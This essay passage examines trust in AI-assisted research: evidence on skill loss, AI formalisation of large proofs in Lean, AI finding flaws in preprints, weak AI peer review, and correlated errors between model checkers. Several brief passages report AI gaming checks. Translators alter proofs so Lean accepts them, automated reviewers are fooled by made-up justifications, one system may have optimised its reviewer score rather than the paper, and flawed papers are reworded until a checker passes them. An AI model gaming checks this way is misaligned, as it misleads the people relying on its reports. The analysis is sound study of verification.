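People will use a tool they don't trust if they can check or discard what it produces. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, while 46% distrusted it. A clear explanation of an AI-generated result saves an expert days of work. But a reader who couldn't judge the original claim may not be able to judge the explanation either, and still has to rely on someone who can.

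The switch to ML-KEM shows that both sides are partly right. Knowledge spreads quickly when a few experts can act for everybody, but slowly when thousands of organisations must each learn what to do. Ryan reports that most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM, little more than two years after NIST finalised it. A few companies could make that decision for billions of people who know nothing about the mathematics behind it. But NIST is still urging organisations to move faster, because each of them has to find and replace the old encryption in its own systems.

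### Losing the skill to check

Trust also depends on some people being able to judge claims directly, and heavy use of AI might leave fewer who can. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do, or that they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but the danger it identifies matters for verification because people who wrongly think they understand a result have no reason to ask for a check.

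There is some evidence for this narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose findings on careers and citations came up earlier, analysed 41.3 million papers. They found that AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% smaller and 22% less engagement among scientists following up the same work. Polanyi's scientists could vouch for one another because their fields overlapped, so less contact would weaken the chain of trust. However, these are correlations, and much of the data predates chatbots.

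Experiments on learning provide more direct evidence. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

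Experienced people may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who looked for growths in the bowel, before and after an AI system became available for some examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change, such as in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, may explain the drop.

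Together, these studies are good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but only suggestive evidence that experts forget what they knew. All of the studies were short, and an effect on the capacity to check work would take longer to appear because today's reviewers learned their trade before AI. If junior programmers and scientists now skip the exercises that taught their senior colleagues to spot mistakes, there will be a shortage of capable reviewers once those colleagues retire.

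### Caution and delay

Slow trust can be reasonable when people could learn something by waiting that would change their decision, because the waiting is then part of the verification. Iowa farmers who planted a trial plot learned something each season about their own soil. Hospitals that tested the sepsis tool on their own patients before relying on it would have found that it missed most cases. Cryptographers who spend the next few months trying to adapt the lattice attack to real key sizes may discover that NIST has to change a standard.

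Waiting does not always produce evidence. A farmer who had watched the neighbours' better harvests for five years was unlikely to learn much from a sixth. An organisation that has not even listed where it uses RSA would also learn little by waiting. The panel said explicitly that the lattice results give no reason to keep the old encryption, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources.

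A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows the risk of such a delay. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a large quantum computer. If an organisation's data must stay secret for x years and the switch to new encryption takes y years, the data is at risk of exposure if such a computer arrives in fewer than x + y years. A hospital whose records must stay private for ten years, and which needs five years to replace its systems, is safe only if nobody builds one within fifteen years. Each year the hospital delays starting adds a year to that figure.

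## Can AI do the checking?

Many of the delays described so far come from a shortage of people who can judge a claim. AI can do some of the judging. It can now rewrite a very long mathematical argument as a formal proof within weeks, and it has found mistakes that referees missed for decades. It is much more reliable when it produces something other people can test, such as a formal proof, a counterexample or a program that reruns an analysis, than when it only gives an opinion on whether a paper is sound or important.

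### Rechecking old theorems

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is roughly 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day. A referee who read ten pages every working day would need almost six years to finish the original proof.

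The agents also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical mistakes, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but in 34 places the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published one. The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps show that no simple group is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the agents' work turned up counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The published proof had therefore been wrong for forty years, although the theorem is true and Axiom proved it another way.

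Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took even less time, with a run that began on 7 August 2026 and lasted 11 days (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*). Kevin Buzzard had been leading a community project with the same goal since 2024, and its members expected to need years. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the work, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about what formalisation can now do (The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

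The agents' method shows why AI is good at this kind of checking. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of one another's work and stopped cooperating. Anthropic then gave them a shared map showing which theorem statements depended on which, so an agent could pick one statement and prove it without understanding the rest. Lean checked each piece, so an agent's faulty reasoning couldn't get into the finished proof. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems this way, and the only mathematical help people gave them was an occasional instruction about what to do next.

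This took about six billion output tokens (word fragments), but individuals can already do smaller jobs. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

AI is also filling gaps in the libraries that formal proofs rely on. On 4 November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Others can import its definitions and theorems into their own proofs.

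Formalisation can also catch errors in ordinary papers. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a collection of formalised papers, including one by Zeilberger (2026), who wrote that the process had found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy fix. Peer review had missed the error. Zeilberger thinks the referees probably read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true. A proof checker can't make that mistake, because it checks every step however plausible the conclusion is.

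### When the formal proof and the paper differ

An AI system that translates a proof into Lean has an incentive to produce something Lean accepts, even if that means changing the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that the written proof may still be wrong. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the written one. This matters to anyone who wants to use the written method elsewhere, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, as long as the formal statement is right.

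Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can always solve. But their result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that an ordinary paper can't be translated faithfully. Zeilberger's paper suggests that AI can at least follow an ordinary paper closely enough to find a bad step.

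Building on formal libraries creates a different problem. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two large libraries to formalise a famous theorem about the largest sporadic simple group. Experts had to check the definitions, as with any formal proof, and also whether an update to either library would change their meaning. This checking takes time, so people are tempted to skip it and keep writing code, which creates what Guu calls "semantic debt".

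### Finding flaws in new research

Most new papers have no formal proof, but AI can still read them. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a cryptography preprint. The preprint claimed a long-sought way to produce very short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, which would let a phone check a distant server's work. Models asked to check a proof often write superficial reviews or invent errors, so the researchers told the model to write a review, check its own criticisms for mistakes, revise the review and repeat the process.

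The final review found a fatal gap between the paper's definition and its construction. The definition required two short summaries of a proof to match for every choice of random numbers, but the construction guaranteed a match only with high probability. An attacker could search for a rare exception and use it to forge a proof of a false statement. Two outside cryptographers confirmed the problem. The preprint's authors agreed, added a warning to their paper and helped to write the case study.

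In another case, the model refuted a 2015 conjecture about a simple method for sharing out items that arrive one at a time. If true, the conjecture would have shown that the method always achieves at least 56.7% of the best possible result. The model found an example with three items and two recipients in which a quantity that the conjecture limited to 20.3 was about 20.43. The researchers verified the arithmetic, which anyone could repeat by hand.

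These are case studies of successes, so they can't show how often the model fails. The cryptographers also said some of its other objections to the preprint were irrelevant. The importance of such false alarms depends on how many there are. Suppose 50 papers in 1,000 have a fatal flaw, and AI finds 30 of them but also wrongly objects to 95 of the 950 sound papers. Experts who follow up all 125 objections will find 30 flawed papers, compared with about six if they had picked 125 papers at random.

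So AI could make the experts nearly five times as productive in this example, even though three quarters of its objections are wrong. But 20 of the 875 papers it didn't object to would still have a fatal flaw. That is 2.3%, compared with 5% before the AI screening. A specific objection from AI is therefore more useful than its approval, because an expert can check whether the objection is right.

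### AI reviewers and replicators

Many people use AI to write reviews rather than to check papers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. A reviewer might have checked the paper carefully and used AI only for the wording, but an editor can't tell whether the reviewer did.

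Tests of AI reviewers have been less encouraging than Google's case studies. Ma reports that in recent tests, AI found far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to be a useful filter. Kong and colleagues say automated reviews can be lenient and open to manipulation. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference in which an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a list of good research practices. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could fool it with made-up justifications.

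That experiment is two years old, and newer models would probably catch more. But a better model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a reviewer can't detect an internally consistent lie in a paper without running the code or looking at the data.

AI can probably repeat a paper's analysis, but judging whether the result supports the paper seems to be harder. In January 2026 the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, explored whether AI could produce an empirical paper by collecting data, analysing it and writing up the results. By November this seemed almost trivial to them. An AI system that can do a whole analysis can presumably repeat somebody else's. But Ma reports that AI did poorly in tests where it had to compare social science papers with the data and code behind them. Kong and colleagues point out that code can also run perfectly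 while carrying out a different method from the one in the paper.

Even a perfect rerun of the analysis can show only that the published numbers follow from the data, not that the effect would appear again in new people. To test that, the Open Science Collaboration had to repeat 100 psychology experiments with new participants.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Checkers also have to decide what deserves their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident that one proposal was better. Other experts would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time,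 and guessing would give 50%.

With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points too high or too low by chance, so the model may have done little better than guessing. It still agreed with the researchers less often than other researchers would. A model with better judgement than the researchers might also agree with them less often, but these results give no evidence that such a model exists.

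AI does better when an experiment can show who was right. In *TasteVal* (2026), which used tasks with measurable outcomes, the best model designed better experiments than human experts. Similarly, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This may be partly because AI companies can train a model on thousands of tasks with a measurable result, but it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

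### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

An obvious way to make AI reviews more reliable is to ask a second model. As with Lean's kernels, this helps only as far as the two models miss different things. Let p be the chance that each checker misses an error, and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both miss it is

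p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss the error if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they happen together than they would if independent. The table gives the results for two checkers that each miss 10% of errors.

| Correlation r | Both miss an error | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
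|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still catches 90% of all errors, but fewer than half of those the first one missed. A worse checker that fails in different ways could be more useful. If it missed 30% of errors, independently of the first, only 3% would get past both.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the actual figure for AI models will vary by task. It is probably well above zero, because companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so all of them may repeat a mistake that is common in textbooks. The risk is greatest when a model reviews its own work, because a model that produced faulty reasoning may also accept it on review.

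Human referees also share blind spots, as the readers of Kempe's false proof did. The best approach is therefore probably to combine people, models and mechanical tests, such as a proof-checking kernel or a laboratory measurement.

### Evidence that people can inspect

You and colleagues draw a practical conclusion. They want AI to carry out checks and leave evidence that people can inspect, instead of imitating human reviews or predicting what score a reviewer would give. In their mathematical model, reviewers verify a fraction q of papers and judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its real value is

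1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × s)

where s is the variance of the errors in those quick judgements divided by the variance of the papers' real value. If s is 1 and reviewers can verify a fifth of the papers, the correlation is 0.78. AI that doubles the number they verify raises it to 0.86. AI that merely predicts their scores doesn't change q, so it doesn't improve the correlation either.

The formula treats every score as a blend of verification and quick judgement. But as You and colleagues word their assumption, reviewers verify some papers and judge the others by appearances. If that is right, the square should be removed, and the two correlations become 0.75 and 0.79. The argument still holds, but the extra checking achieves less.

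Some checks leave much better evidence than others.

| Question | What AI can hand over | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theorem follow from the axioms? | A formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| Is this conjecture false? | A counterexample | The arithmetic |
| Do the published numbers follow from the data? | Code that anyone can rerun | Whether the data and method suit the question |
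| Does the argument have a gap? | The two passages that conflict | Whether the conflict matters |
| Is the research important? | An opinion | Almost everything |

AI is most useful for the questions near the top, where checking its answer takes far less work than finding it.

### Who pays for the checking?

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for checking that people put off. For example, a researcher may ask AI for an explanation, design an experiment around it and write a paper, all without checking whether the explanation is right. Playing with an unchecked idea creates no debt until the researcher relies on it for a further claim or decision. The debt then grows as more work depends on the idea.

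If the researcher then submits the paper, the referees have to check what the researcher didn't. This takes them longer than it would have taken the researcher, because they didn't see which claims came from AI and have to reconstruct what depends on what. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers keep a map of their claims, assumptions, sources and tests that records who has checked each one. Before a project moves to its next stage, a named person would either complete the missing checks or openly accept the risk. AI could maintain the map, but people would decide what counts as verified.

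Ma suggests publishing a similar map, called a blueprint, alongside each paper. Suppose a blueprint takes the author five hours to prepare and saves half an hour for each of three referees and 20 careful readers. It would save them 11.5 hours in total, more than twice the time it took to prepare. If only the referees read the paper closely, the blueprint would take more time than it saved. The blueprint is still a prototype, and AI could fill one in with plausible but false links as easily as it writes a plausible paper.

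Full automation would relieve people of most of this work. Software already comes close to doing so for formal proofs, once experts have agreed on the statement to be proved. In other work, it is harder to tell whether an automated system is improving its research or only its scores. Kong and colleagues describe a system that reviewed and revised a paper repeatedly overnight, until its score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. The paper may have improved, or the system may have learned what earns a higher score from the reviewer.

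If a journal relied entirely on AI to check papers, authors could reword a flawed paper until it passed. Suppose the checker has a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw each time it reads a newly worded version. An author who tries seven versions has a 52% chance of getting the flaw past it at least once. The journal could limit resubmissions, but authors with access to a similar model could test versions on it before submitting. Rewording wouldn't get a false theorem past a sound proof checker, though, or make a failed drug work.
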